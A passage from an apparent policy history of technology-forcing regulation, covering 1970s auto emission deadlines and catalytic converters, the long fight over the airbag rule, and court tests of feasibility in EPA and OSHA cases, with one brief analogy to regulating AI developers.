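Ruckelshaus meant 1976 to be the final date. The table follows Dexter and Chen and colleagues in showing how it slipped.

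| Decision | Model year for 0.41 g hydrocarbons and 3.4 g carbon monoxide | Model year for 0.4 g nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, April and July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 and 1981 | none (1.0 g from 1981) |

The delay of March 1975 came from a fear that converters would emit harmful amounts of sulfuric acid, which irritates the lungs. Gasoline contains a little sulfur, and researchers had found that catalysts turned some of it into the acid. In a *Science* article by Constance Holden, which Edmund Muskie had the Senate print in *Clean Air Act* (1975), an EPA researcher said the danger already looked exaggerated. Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year anyway. Dexter says the feared amounts of acid never appeared.

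In June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to keep the interim limits until 1981. In the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), a reporter pointed out that the National Academy of Sciences had said three weeks earlier that the original limits were achievable. John Quarles, EPA's deputy administrator, replied that the administration disagreed. He said officials whose main concern was not pollution were naturally more cautious about what companies could build into 10 or 11 million cars by a given year. By then, the dispute over feasibility was largely about cost, fuel and how much risk to take with production.

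### Nitrogen oxides and the three-way catalyst

Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion joins nitrogen and oxygen from the air. Removing these gases requires the opposite of oxidation, a reaction called reduction, in which a catalyst takes the oxygen away. An oxidation catalyst works best with spare oxygen in the exhaust, but that oxygen interferes with reduction.

Manufacturers at first avoided the problem by designing engines to produce less nitrogen oxide. They sent some exhaust back through the cylinders and delayed the spark, which made the engine less efficient. Another option was a dual catalyst. The engine would run on extra fuel so that little oxygen was left in the exhaust, a first catalyst would reduce the nitrogen oxides, and a pump would add air for a second, ordinary oxidation catalyst. This worked in principle, but the extra fuel was expensive.

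The three-way catalyst does both jobs in one unit, usually with platinum and rhodium. It works only when the engine gets almost exactly as much air as it needs to burn the fuel, about 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel. At that ratio, the oxygen the catalyst removes from nitrogen oxides can oxidize the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Slightly more air sharply reduces the removal of nitrogen oxides, and slightly less lets the other two pollutants through.

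An ordinary carburetor could not hold the mixture that steady, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. If the sensor detects too much oxygen, a small computer adds fuel, and if it detects too little, the computer cuts back. The catalyst therefore needs a control system that keeps correcting the mixture while the car is running.

Engelhard, Volvo, Saab and the German parts maker Bosch developed such a system together. In June 1976 California's air regulator announced results for four Volvos. After an allowance for wear over 50,000 miles, they averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, well below the original limits. They also used less fuel than Volvos with the older controls.

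General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs had called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility" early in 1975. American companies had spent much more on catalysts, but Volvo and Saab had a stronger commercial reason to use this one. Swedish wages and a rising currency were making their cars expensive in America, and the companies wanted a technical advantage as a selling point. Dexter thinks that without these foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown the system was practical for mass production, and Congress might have weakened the standards.

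Congress still relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit the next year. The 1977 amendments set it at 1.0 gram from 1981 and kept 0.4 only as a research objective, the magazine Resources reported. Critics of the Volvo results reasonably objected that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that rhodium was scarce, and that Volvo had tested only four-cylinder cars, when many Americans drove sixes and eights. Manufacturers were selling three-way systems on larger engines by the 1979 model year, which answered the objection about engine size.

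Even the new dates had exceptions. EPA let about a third of gasoline cars in 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide instead of 3.4, and small American manufacturers could apply for a looser nitrogen oxide limit.

### Costs and results

In March 1973 Chrysler warned in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement that the new standards could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car for five years. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chrysler included fuel, repairs and the stricter 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides. In 2002 dollars, Chrysler's figure is over $5,000, while the later estimates collected by Chen and colleagues put the actual cost of emission equipment on a 1981 car, when it was most expensive,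 at about $875 to $1,350. Drivers of 1975 cars with converters probably saved money overall, by between $65 and $310 in the estimates Chen and colleagues cite.

Forecasts for the 1981 step were closer together. In 2002 dollars, EPA expected the new limits to add $388 to the cost of a 1979 car, General Motors $529 and Ford $596. EPA later compared forecasts with outcomes and found that its own had usually been within 20 percent, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. But EPA was judging its own forecasts, and Chen and colleagues say that regulators generally underestimated costs. The researchers could not detect the cost of the standards in car prices, because oil shocks, recessions and fuel economy rules were affecting prices at the same time.

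The 1981 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about 95 percent below the emissions of uncontrolled cars, and the limit for nitrogen oxides was about 70 percent below. Under later rules, new passenger vehicles have become 98 to 99 percent cleaner than those of the 1960s for most tailpipe pollutants, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*.

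Cars that passed the official test did not always stay clean. In November 1978 EPA ordered Chrysler to recall its 1975 cars that had converters and certain large engines. Judge J. Skelly Wright recorded in a later case that a substantial number of them exceeded the carbon monoxide limit on the road, even when owners had maintained them properly. The National Academy had warned in 1973 that this might happen, because few cars had yet faced the stresses of ordinary driving.

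### Refinement or invention

For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the rule mostly forced firms to refine and mass-produce an existing technology. Companies were already selling catalytic converters for mining machinery in the 1950s. Three of the four devices that California certified in 1964 were oxidation catalysts, two of them from teams that included Grace and Universal Oil Products. The industry still had difficult work to do in 1971. It needed a catalyst that could survive 50,000 miles of heat and vibration, fuel that would not poison it, and factories that could make ten million a year.

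The three-way system comes closer to invention. Chemists had known for some years that rhodium could remove nitrogen oxides, and Universal Oil Products had proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but joining the catalyst to a sensor and a computer that controlled the engine was new in a production car. Equitable Growth (2016), the think tank that published Johnson's history, says regulation forced companies to start using computers to control engines, and the technology then developed independently. Even so, the system was a new combination of parts whose principles engineers already understood, and regulators relaxed the emissions limit that was hardest to meet without it.

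A short deadline may also have favored the catalytic converter, the older device, over new engines. Ruckelshaus complained in 1973 that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the carmakers had begun work on other engines early in 1971, though he admitted this was hindsight. In 1974 researchers from Columbia, Harvard and MIT recommended delaying the final limits because they feared companies would otherwise commit to catalysts and have no money left for better engines. Ruckelshaus thought strict limits would help Honda, since buyers would see the advantages of its engine and competitors would have to copy it. But most manufacturers kept the engines they had and bought converters.

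## The passive restraint and airbag rule, 1969 to 1998

Carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule while engineers were still trying to make catalysts last 50,000 miles. In July 1969 the US Department of Transportation announced that it wanted airbags in all new cars by January 1, 1972. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) described the requirement as "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again". Eight years later Congress settled the matter by requiring airbags in cars built from September 1997. The requirement went through about 60 official notices along the way.

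### Why the government wanted airbags

A 1966 law gave the department power to set safety standards for new cars. Its Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts, but most people did not wear them. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, Judge John Peck (1972) recorded that 20 to 30 percent used lap belts and only 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder strap.

The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. In an airbag, a sensor detects the sudden slowing of a crash and releases gas into a bag in front of the occupant. The bag then deflates, and the whole sequence takes less than half a second. The department later also accepted automatic seat belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the occupant without buckling.

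Standard 208 was a performance standard that required a car to protect instrumented dummies when it hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. A dummy's chest could not slow at more than 60 times the force of gravity, except for very brief peaks, and the load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. A head injury score, calculated from the strength and duration of the deceleration, had to stay below 1,000. The carmakers said only an airbag could pass, and Peck found nothing in the record to contradict them.

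The table shows how the deadline moved.

| Decision | Date for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| First proposal, July 1969 | January 1972 |
| Revised proposal, 1970 | January 1973 |
| Final rule, November 1970 | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| Amendment, February 1972 | August 1975 |
| Extension, 1975 | August 1976 |
| Secretary Coleman, December 1976 | none |
| Secretary Adams, 1977 | 1982 to 1984 models, large cars first |
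| Secretary Lewis, 1981 | one year's delay for large cars, then none |
| Secretary Dole, 1984 | September 1986 to September 1989, in stages |
| Congress, 1991 | airbags in cars from September 1997 and light trucks from September 1998 |

In the early 1970s the airbag was at roughly the same stage as the catalytic converter. It worked in prototypes, but nobody had mass-produced it. General Motors announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection, but in February 1972 it cut its immediate plans to an experimental system in up to 1,000 cars. Two suppliers, Eaton and Irvin Industries, said they could already meet the front-seat requirements, but the carmakers complained of noise, unreliable sensors and danger to people sitting in the wrong position. Eaton had not yet solved the problem of what an inflating airbag would do to a child standing near the dashboard, but it expected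 to do so "in the near future".

### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of importers asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the standard. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, was in charge of the rule. The 1966 law required safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms".

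The companies argued first that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed. Peck disagreed because Congress had told the agency to consider whether industry had the technological ability to meet a standard, which would be pointless if every standard had to rely on existing devices. A House committee had also rejected amendments from the carmakers' association that would have tied standards to the industry's pace of innovation. Peck concluded that NHTSA could demand performance that companies would reach only by spending more on safety technology than they otherwise would, but that it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If the technology still needed work as the deadline approached, he wrote, the agency should consider changing the date or even abandoning the project.

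The companies won on the meaning of "objective". Peck held that a compliance test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. He also held that a rational procedure must be able to settle whether a car has passed, based on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. He took this definition from comments by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that was supporting the rule in court.

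NHTSA's dummy did not meet the requirement of objectivity. The specification let a manufacturer give the dummy a very stiff or very loose neck, which changed the forces on its head. It also left too much freedom in how the chest responded to pressure and how the head was built. Two laboratories could therefore crash identical cars, each with a dummy that met the specification, and get different results. The engineering society that wrote the specification had intended it for research, and its own subcommittee said it could serve only as a guide. NHTSA had never claimed that the dummy was fully objective, only that it was the best available.

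NHTSA offered to publish better specifications later and, in the meantime, not to penalize a company whose car passed the company's own properly run test but failed the government's, if the dummies had caused the difference. Peck called the second promise "illusory" because NHTSA itself would have to judge whether they had. He held that NHTSA could make a company invent a safety device, but that the company could not "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device" to measure it. He struck out the paragraph specifying the dummy and ordered NHTSA to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had issued an adequate specification.

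Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only that the required result must be measurable, and a limit on the force to a dummy's chest plainly was. The 1966 law mentioned standards and methods of testing compliance separately, so he saw no reason both had to be ready at the same time. Nobody had needed such a sophisticated dummy before the airbag, and he expected the two technologies to advance together. He thought NHTSA could make the industry help develop the test, as long as companies knew its final form a reasonable time before the standard took effect.

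Miller was probably right about research, since engineers had already improved airbags considerably using imperfect dummies. But a company also has to decide when a design is good enough to build factories for, and it can't sensibly do that if the car might fail a test with another, equally valid dummy. Requiring AI developers to invent both safer systems and ways to prove them safe would follow Miller's view, which lost by two votes to one. The ruling interpreted the wording of one law, though, and Congress could write another law differently.

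In this case the missing measure was fairly easy to supply. Engineers already knew what forces they wanted to record and had to specify how the dummy should be built. NHTSA adopted a much more detailed specification in 1973, based on a General Motors dummy. The ruling therefore explains only a small part of the delay that followed. NHTSA had already moved the deadline for full passive protection to August 1975 ten months before the ruling. That postponement followed a presidential intervention, according to *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation (Albaum, 2005).

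### The ignition interlock and the loss of public support

The February 1972 amendment gave carmakers an alternative for the two model years before August 1975. They could install seat belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front seat had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock because it let them put off airbags.

The interlock was an interim measure meant to give carmakers more time before the passive restraint rule took effect. Drivers hated it, and it damaged support for the rule. In 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply. It also banned continuous warning buzzers and gave itself the power to veto any future standard that companies could meet with something other than seat belts.

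The one serious attempt to sell airbags in these years also failed. General Motors ordered 100,000 airbag sensors from Eaton and offered airbags on some models from 1974 to 1976. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them, even though, as Lee and colleagues point out, choosing an airbag let buyers avoid the unpopular interlock. The company then gave up on airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

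In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a new hearing on the future of the standard. That December William Coleman, the secretary of transportation, found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected widespread public resistance. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to get people used to the restraints. Brock Adams, who succeeded him within weeks, thought the trial unnecessary and ordered passive restraints in all cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that the restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

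Some opponents told the courts that Adams had ignored public reaction and possible hazards, while others complained that he was giving the companies too much time. The D.C. Circuit (1979) rejected both challenges and upheld his order. Companies then began preparing to comply.

### The 1981 rescission and State Farm

Andrew Lewis, President Reagan's first secretary of transportation, reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA rescinded it by the end of the year. The agency still considered airbags effective but argued that manufacturers no longer planned to use them. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99 percent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and NHTSA thought so many people would detach them that the rule might not be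 worth its cost of about $1 billion.

NHTSA originally required automatic belts to stay connected. In April 1974 it agreed to allow detachable belts with a conventional latch, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to reattach them. When Congress banned those devices a few months later, the agency dropped the condition but continued to allow the latch.

The insurer State Farm challenged the rescission. All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had acted unlawfully because it had not considered requiring airbags. Justice White reasoned that if one permitted device no longer worked, the obvious response was to stop permitting it. An agency must give a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a rule, just as it must for adopting one.

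Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits had found that people wore manual belts 34 percent of the time and automatic ones 84 percent. NHTSA objected that these cars had interlocks and that their buyers were unusual. But belt use also rose from 31 to 70 percent in the 1980 Chevrolet Chevette, which had no interlock, and this weakened the first objection. White accepted that judging such studies was the agency's job, but he pointed out that forgetfulness would increase the use of automatic belts, since a reattached belt would keep working until someone disconnected it again.

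Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, thought the agency had adequately explained its position on detachable belts. He added that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and public resistance differently from the last one. The decision limited how abruptly an agency could drop a standard, but it couldn't restore the lost time. In October 1982 NHTSA, relying on manufacturers' statements, told the appeals court that manufacturers could not practicably comply before September 1985. The rescission had given them little reason to keep preparing, so cancelling the original deadline helped make an early replacement impossible.

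### Dole's phase-in and the 1991 law

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the next secretary, restored the passive restraint requirement in stages. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* gives the terms. Each company had to equip 10 percent of the cars it built after September 1, 1986 with passive restraints, then 25 percent, 40 percent and, from September 1989, all of them. During the phase-in, a car that protected the driver with an airbag, or any passive system except an automatic belt, counted as one and a half cars toward the quota.

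Under Dole's rule, the requirement would end if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat belt laws that met certain criteria by April 1, 1989. She considered such laws a cheap and effective way to save lives immediately. They would also have spared the companies the expense of passive restraints. States never passed enough qualifying laws, so the requirement stayed in force.

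Dole chose not to require airbags in every car. She estimated that an airbag would cost $320, while the manufacturers said $800. The Justice Department noted in a later case that she also feared a backlash in which people would disable their airbags. She thought drivers would accept airbags more readily if they could buy a car without them, and that requiring a single device might discourage companies from inventing a better one.

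Carmakers at first complied mainly with automatic belts. Chrysler then made driver airbags standard in all its American-made cars in 1988, and Ford began adding them in 1989. Albaum writes that airbags prevailed over automatic belts because customers thought airbags were safer, and that by the early 1990s airbags had strong sales appeal. He was an insurance executive on the board of the institute that sponsored his book, and both his company and the institute campaigned for airbags, but he gives market demand much of the credit. Lee and colleagues think earlier writers gave demand too much credit, and they cite patents as evidence that regulation encouraged airbag research.

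In 1991 Congress required airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, along with manual belts. This was a technology-following rule, since companies were already selling airbags in large numbers. It required a particular device instead of letting carmakers choose their method. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, find that NHTSA had largely given up on new rules by the mid-1980s. When it returned to them, it also mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may well have led to more deaths.

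### The people the test left out

The standard's test dummy represented a man 5 feet 9 inches tall. Because most people did not wear seat belts when NHTSA designed the rule, companies had to show that the airbag alone could protect him in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. An unbelted man starts moving toward the dashboard almost at once, so the bag has to inflate fast and hard to catch him.

In the 1990s airbags killed people who were too close to them when they inflated, sometimes in minor collisions that they would otherwise have survived. The victims included small drivers sitting close to the steering wheel, children thrown forward by hard braking, and babies in rear-facing seats, which put their heads very near the dashboard.

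NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008 to front airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the victims were children, many of them unbelted. The agency estimates that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017. The two figures cover different periods, and investigators can identify deaths caused by airbags more directly than deaths prevented. Even so, airbags have clearly saved far more people than they have killed.

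That total does not show who gained and who lost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Only Smart Air Bag Mandate is No Mandate at All*, written by opponents of the rule, argued that airbags gave children aged 12 and under no net benefit and were less than half as effective at preventing deaths as NHTSA had predicted. They fell short partly because many more people had begun wearing seat belts, which left fewer for airbags to save. Science Serving Society's *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, another critical account, still estimated that airbags reduced all US road deaths by almost 5 percent in 2003, when fewer than half of road users had airbag protection.

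Regulators had long known of the danger to children. The 1972 court record mentions the child by the dashboard, and in 1984 Dole gave the difficulty of protecting small children who were out of position as one of her reasons for not requiring airbags in every car. But the official test did not include a child dummy. Peck had required the dummy to give consistent readings, and had expressly left open the carmakers' other complaint, that it poorly predicted what would happen to a human being. The improved dummy of 1973 made the readings consistent, but the test still left out the people most at risk.

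In 1997 NHTSA let companies test protection for unbelted people on a sled instead of crashing a whole car into a barrier, so they could quickly introduce less forceful airbags. Nearly nine in ten of the airbag-caused deaths NHTSA counted up to 2008 happened in vehicles from before the 1998 model year. In 1998 Congress ordered a new standard that would protect people of different sizes, belted or not, while minimizing the danger from airbags.

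The resulting rule of 2000, as NHTSA described it, brought back the barrier crash test for unbelted occupants and added a range of dummies, including a small woman and children of several ages. Companies could meet the rule with sensors that recognized a child and switched the airbag off, or with bags that inflated more gently when someone was too close. Lee and colleagues note that the 1998 law envisaged technology beyond the state of the art at the time, with a phase-in to finish by 2006. The new rule was therefore also technology-forcing, and its tests now covered the people whom the first rule had harmed.

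### Why exhaust control moved faster

Lee and colleagues call the two car programs close to an ideal natural experiment for historians. From 1970, the same companies faced two new federal agencies and two demanding sets of rules. By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, but airbags did not become common until about 15 years later.

Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and how the agencies carried out the rules, and deny that airbags were harder or more expensive to adopt. As Lee and colleagues summarize their account, EPA's deadlines were more credible because the agency needed an act of Congress to delay them, while NHTSA could postpone its own. A carmaker that wanted more time from NHTSA only had to persuade the Department of Transportation, and could try again under each new secretary.

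EPA also put off its exhaust limits, in 1973 and again in 1975, but the Clean Air Act kept such delays short, and the interim limits still led companies to install catalytic converters. NHTSA's postponements left people with the interlock or with ordinary seat belts that they were not wearing. The 1966 law set no passive restraint target, so a secretary could abandon the idea without changing anything Congress had written.

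Lee and colleagues reply that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". They argue that General Motors' ability to put an airbag in a car by 1973 does not show that the system was as ready as a catalytic converter, especially when carmakers and suppliers had to develop it together. They assert this difference more than they demonstrate it, because their patent counts measure inventive activity, not how well a 1973 airbag worked. The deaths of the 1990s are better evidence for their view, because the danger to children was a real engineering problem that engineers had not solved by the first deadlines. However, a firm deadline and a test that covered children might have made them solve it sooner.

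The public also had much more influence over airbags. Drivers hardly noticed a catalytic converter, and by 1975 it was saving them fuel. An airbag added several hundred dollars to the price of a car that already had seat belts, which protected people very well if they wore them. Opponents could therefore argue for belt laws instead of airbags, and Dole's exit clause gave them a reason to. There was no similarly cheap alternative for cleaning exhaust. EPA also started with a working emissions test, while NHTSA spent three years defending a crash-test dummy that nobody considered fully specified.

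The two programs differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered, and Albaum warns that a single case can never establish a generalization. But Gerard and Lave's explanation fits 1976 to 1984 particularly well. Coleman suspended the rule after finding the technology feasible, and Lewis's department rescinded it while NHTSA still considered airbags sound. Lee and colleagues' explanation fits the early 1970s better, because the test dummy was inadequate and the risk to children was unresolved.

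## How courts judge standards that exceed existing technology, from 1973

The airbag ruling of 1972 let an agency require a device that nobody had finished developing, but it did not settle how the agency could show that the device would be ready. The agency could not test 1975 cars in 1972, so it had to rely on prediction. Later cases therefore depended on how reliable such a prediction has to be and which side loses when the evidence is insufficient.

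### International Harvester and the limits of prediction

EPA could delay the 1975 exhaust limits only if the technology to meet them was not "available". It refused, and the carmakers' appeal depended on what that word meant. General Motors argued that it meant technology that existed when the company applied for the delay. Judge Leventhal disagreed. Companies needed about two years to prepare for production, and their own engineers admitted that they could keep improving a design during that time, so EPA could count likely improvements. But he ruled that the agency had to give reasons for its predictions rather than consult a "crystal ball".

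Almost every car the companies had tested exceeded the limits. EPA adjusted the results by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to predict its emissions at 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used 0.80, which meant the car would get cleaner as it aged. A car emitting 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 by EPA's method and 0.75 by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41. EPA assumed that owners would replace the converter once, which would help, but it never explained why there should be no deterioration at all.

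General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalyst EPA preferred. EPA took the emissions of General Motors cars without converters and calculated how much an Engelhard converter, tested mostly on Fords, would reduce them. Its forecast for the three largest companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. Leventhal wrote that EPA might reply that a single working light bulb proves the principle, but that EPA did not yet have a working example.

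The law put the burden of proof on the companies, which held the data. Leventhal thought their test results were enough to show, on the balance of the evidence, that the technology was not available. EPA could still overcome those results with a forecast based on calculations, but the burden then moved to EPA to show that its method was reliable, since it had designed the method and knew most about it.

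The court decided how much to demand of EPA by comparing the harm of wrongly granting a year's delay with the harm of wrongly refusing it. The Academy had estimated that the delay would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Strict limits might even make the air worse for a while, if buyers kept their old cars to avoid expensive new ones that stalled. A wrong refusal might leave companies unable to sell their cars, and about one American job in seven depended on car production. Leventhal concluded that a wrong refusal was the greater risk. The same reasoning would favour the regulator if one more year of the hazard could do great damage.

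EPA could in theory have closed the industry in 1975, but Leventhal wrote that it "would undoubtedly never" use this power. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, concluded that if EPA refused the delay and turned out to be wrong, it could relax the limits later, but that it probably could not tighten them again after granting an unneeded delay.

Leventhal objected that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, EPA would probably loosen the limits to what General Motors could meet, after Ford had equipped its factories for the strict ones. Ford would then be selling cars that drove worse than its competitor's, with no legal advantage to make up for it. A manager who foresaw this would have reason not to get too far ahead, which makes regulatory hold-up worse.

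He thought that allowing a delay as a limited "safety valve" would make it easier to enforce the final deadline strictly, and would not weaken the law. He also agreed with EPA that the companies had no right to keep selling every model, as long as they could meet the basic demand for cars. The court told EPA to decide again within 60 days, which led to the April 1973 decision.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He said he did not know enough about deterioration factors to tell whether EPA's statistics were sound, and he doubted that his colleagues should be trying to judge them. He wanted courts to make the agency open its method to criticism before it decided. In 1972 EPA had published its technical appendix more than two months after its decision. Its exchange with companies over its draft method in March 1973 was close to what Bazelon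 had asked for.

### The diesel trap and the three-part showing

Eight years later the same court reviewed a much longer-range forecast. Diesel cars gave off 30 to 70 times as much soot as gasoline cars. In 1980 EPA limited their soot emissions to 0.60 grams per mile from 1982 and 0.20 grams from 1985. Models on sale in 1979 ranged from 0.23 grams for a Volkswagen Rabbit to 0.84 for a large Oldsmobile. To bring the worst cars down to 0.20, EPA counted on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off to prevent clogging.

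The law required soot traps to last 50,000 miles, and none reported to EPA had done so. The best lasted 12,800 miles on a General Motors Opel, driven without hills, hard acceleration or speeds above 45 miles per hour, and by the end it was catching 55 percent of the soot. General Motors argued that nobody could set a date for a device that performed this poorly. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought the limits were too weak.

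Judge Abner Mikva, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that an agency makes a reasonable prediction if it answers any theoretical objections to the technology, identifies the major steps that remain, and gives plausible reasons for believing that industry can complete each step in time. The agency does not have to solve every engineering problem itself, or rebut speculation that something unforeseen might go wrong.

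EPA met this test. Nobody disputed that burning off the soot could restore a filter. EPA and General Motors also agreed that the system still lacked a durable and efficient filter material, a way to ignite the soot, and a control to start the burning at the right moment. Durability was the hardest problem, and EPA pointed to rapid progress over the previous eighteen months and to several materials that worked well when new. General Motors itself had told EPA that production for 1985 was possible.

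Mikva required less proof from EPA than Leventhal had because the deadline was further away. A longer lead time makes a forecast less certain, but it also gives engineers more time to prove it right. If they fail, the agency can relax the standard before anyone has built a factory, so the company furthest ahead isn't penalized, as Ford might have been. A judge also had less to check. In 1972 EPA had reinterpreted existing test results, which statisticians can examine, whereas no known technique can calculate when engineers will solve a design problem.

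An agency therefore needs less evidence for a distant prediction than for a near one. That is defensible if someone reviews the prediction before companies have to commit themselves. But the test excludes rules that require a result nobody knows how to achieve, because the agency can't name the remaining steps, however much lead time it allows.

Judge Roger Robb accepted the three-part test but thought EPA had failed it. "Pious hope and speculation cannot take the place of evidence," he wrote. General Motors had been working on soot control since 1974 and had tried materials from at least 16 manufacturers, but its best trap had lasted only about a quarter of the required distance.

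Robb's forecast proved more accurate. In January 1984 EPA postponed the 0.20 gram limit to the 1987 model year because traps were not ready. Mercedes-Benz fitted traps to the diesel cars it sold in California in 1985 and then across the country, but they proved troublesome, and the company later replaced many for free. By then Americans had largely stopped buying diesel cars, so few manufacturers still needed a trap. Filters became standard on new American diesels only in the late 2000s.

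Mikva explicitly said the court was not deciding whether EPA was right, so the missed date doesn't show he decided the case wrongly. EPA also changed the deadline in advance, which he had expected it could do. But a standard that passes this test may still not be met by its original date, and a judge's approval adds little to the engineering evidence.

### Workplace limits: vinyl chloride, lead and cotton dust

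The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on toxic substances at work. A 1970 law tells it to protect workers from material harm to their health "to the extent feasible". Courts had to decide what that phrase allowed when a dispute arose over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make the plastic PVC. By May 1974, companies and health officials had linked the gas to a rare liver cancer and reported 13 deaths. OSHA cut the limit from 500 parts per million to 50 in April 1974, and to 1 in October. No expert could identify a safe level, so OSHA had aimed for the lowest concentration that instruments could detect.

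In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit upheld OSHA's vinyl chloride limit of 1 part per million, although OSHA conceded that it had no evidence of any manufacturer reaching that level. A consultant's report had estimated that engineering could practically reduce levels in PVC plants only to 10 to 15 parts per million. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on the case, wrote that the government was "not restricted by the status quo" and that the companies needed more faith in their own technical abilities. He had some grounds for saying so, since Goodrich had cut levels at several plants from 35 or 40 parts per million to 12 or 13 within months. Many companies also still sent workers inside the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, while others cleaned them with machinery or high-pressure water.

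The decision was less bold than it sounds, because the rule let companies use respirators where engineering controls could not meet the standard, so they could comply without new technology.

Judge Skelly Wright worked out the feasibility test most fully in 1980, in the D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*. OSHA had cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, and had given some industries up to ten years to meet it without respirators. Wright held that OSHA must prove a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA can point to technology already in use, or to technology already conceived that firms could refine and install by the deadline. It must also estimate the costs and show that they are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if they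 ruin some marginal firms.

If OSHA shows this much, courts presume that the limit is feasible, and a company that later misses it can defend itself by proving otherwise. Wright admitted that the standard of proof was "somewhat circular", since the agency may not learn whether a new control works until industry has installed it. He asked OSHA for less proof at the start because companies could get relief later. He still sent the rule back for a number of industries because the agency had not adequately examined whether they could comply.

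In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the cotton industry's argument that OSHA also had to show that a rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. Justice William Brennan read "feasible" as "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. The feasibility requirement also limited what OSHA could demand. A union had asked for a cotton dust limit of 100 micrograms, but OSHA chose 200 for yarn-making because it thought 100 was beyond the industry's technical capabilities.

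### How OSHA's predictions turned out

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's forecasts for eight rules with what happened. PVC and vinyl chloride makers complied within about 18 months. They spent $228 million to $278 million, while OSHA's consultant had predicted about $1 billion. OSHA had anticipated most of their measures, but companies also commercialized a new process for stripping vinyl chloride gas out of the plastic.

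Textile firms met the cotton dust limits for about $83 million a year, less than a third of OSHA's estimate of $280 million. They were replacing old machinery anyway to become more competitive, and the new machines made less dust.

The lead rule was much less successful in secondary smelting, which recovers lead from scrap such as old batteries. In early 1994, lead levels in the air at these plants were still well above the limit OSHA had set in 1978. The only American smelter using the Bergsoe process, a new technology that OSHA had relied on, went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. A long fall in the price of lead left companies with little money to invest, and most relied on respirators and better hygiene. Lead in workers' blood fell markedly, partly because of EPA's separate rules on lead in the environment. The smelters spent far less than OSHA had forecast, but mainly because they had not installed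 most of the equipment, so their low spending is not evidence of successful innovation.

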